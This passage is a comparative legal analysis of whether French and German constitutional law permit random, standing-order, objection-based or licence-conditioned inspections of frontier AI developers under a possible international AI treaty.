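The hardest variation for France is a visit that doesn't have to be justified by the firm's conduct. A treaty would need such visits because inspectors who went only where they already suspected something might never visit a careful cheat. If a random draw covered a quarter of the declared sites each year, a firm that cheated for three years would have a 42% chance (0.75³) of escaping a visit, and it could not know in advance whether it would.

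A German entry power suits random inspections well, because the 1971 conditions do not require suspicion. The firm might argue that a visit to a randomly chosen site cannot be "necessary". The likely answer is that the system of visits has to be necessary, rather than each visit, and that random selection protects firms from arbitrary choices. The case is stronger if the statute covers only the largest clusters, a limit that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends along with protection for trade secrets.

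A French visit and seizure requires grounds for suspecting wrongdoing, and the judge has to check them. A random visit has no such grounds. The only basis for the application would be that a computer in The Hague, for example, had picked the address at random. Signing it would be exactly what the Council objected to in 1983, so a judge who took the duty to check seriously would have to refuse.

France may still be able to have random visits. A judge can instead check that the site is on the list, that the draw took place properly and that the inspectors will stay within their mandate. French chemical weapons law already gives judges a similar task when a firm objects to a routine inspection. The data protection authority also inspects firms it does not suspect of anything. Both procedures seem suitable for a tour or a request for logs. They would be a poor basis for a random search that copied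 files, and Germany could not allow such a search, since its judges need facts that point to a breach.

Some proposals go further and would keep inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues want continuing physical access to the chips at first, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes cameras inside the hall, which inspectors might install themselves. Neither constitution clearly provides for this. The German conditions concern visits at suitable hours, not inspectors stationed in the building. A permanent camera might even count as technical surveillance under Article 13, which requires a judge's order and a serious danger, although a camera that points only at racks of chips is far from what that provision was meant to prevent. A legislature that wants a permanent presence will probably seek the firm's consent.

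### Four ways to write the statute

In Germany, a specific entry power is the natural choice for touring the site and inspecting logs. Officials can act quickly and do not need grounds for suspicion, and the firm can read in advance what it has to tolerate.

A statute that lists chip counts, power readings and training logs might be out of date within a few years if developers change how they train models, but an open phrase such as "all necessary technical checks" may be too vague to meet the German Constitutional Court's 1971 conditions. Parliament could set the purposes and limits in the statute and put the list in a regulation that ministers update. In France, a power to force entry without any judge would be risky even for business premises, given the Strasbourg court's judgment in *Colas Est*.

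Once a year, a judge could issue a standing authorisation to inspect all declared sites, so that inspectors could arrive at any of them without a new application. This would preserve surprise and save time.

A standing order also fails in the cases where a judge matters most. France's Constitutional Council objected to blanket authorisations in 1983, and the six-month limit on German search orders would rule out an annual one. A standing order might be acceptable for tours, but German law does not require a judge for those. An on-call judge who knows the field and can rule on individual applications within hours would be more useful.

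Under the French data protection model, the developer can object to an inspection, and a judge rules on the refusal within 48 hours.

A firm could easily delete a log within forty-eight hours. The statute could let the escort seal the relevant computers while the judge decides, although sealing a machine in the middle of a training run could be very expensive for the firm. A less disruptive method would be to make the firm deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Scher mentions a similar tool, a signed ledger of a developer's code that auditors could check later. If the firm refused access on Tuesday, it could not rewrite the fingerprinted logs unnoticed before Thursday. It could still destroy them, but the inspectors would know that something was missing. The fingerprints would not help if the firm had recorded false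 logs from the start.

**Consent as a condition of a licence.** Parliament could require a licence for training above a certain size and limit it to developers that agree to admit inspectors. Neither country has such a licence, but some companies already accept outsiders. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that US laboratories have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A licence could cover resident inspectors and cameras, which fit badly into the other models.

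Such consent may not be free, because a developer that cannot do business without the licence has little choice. German law allows people to waive a basic right in a particular case only if they do so voluntarily. The Conseil d'État treated the right to refuse a data protection inspection as a safeguard only if the firm knew about it and could use it in practice. On the other hand, nobody is obliged to train very large models, and a company that enters a regulated trade knows that inspectors will come, as the crafts association argued in the painter's case.

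The second argument is reasonable for tours and logs, but if it also covered searches, Parliament could require a licence for every trade, make consent to searches a condition, and leave businesses with no protection under Article 13(2). A court would therefore probably disregard the consent and examine the licence condition as a restriction imposed by the state, which has to be proportionate and cannot remove the judge's role in ordering searches.

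If a licensed developer turns the inspectors away, the authority could suspend its licence and order it to stop training, without forcing entry. The developer would keep its right to refuse, but it would be under great pressure to let the inspectors in, so it would need a quick way to challenge the suspension in court. Suspension would not work against a company that never applied for a licence, so the state would still need a power to search for undeclared chips, with a judge's authorisation.
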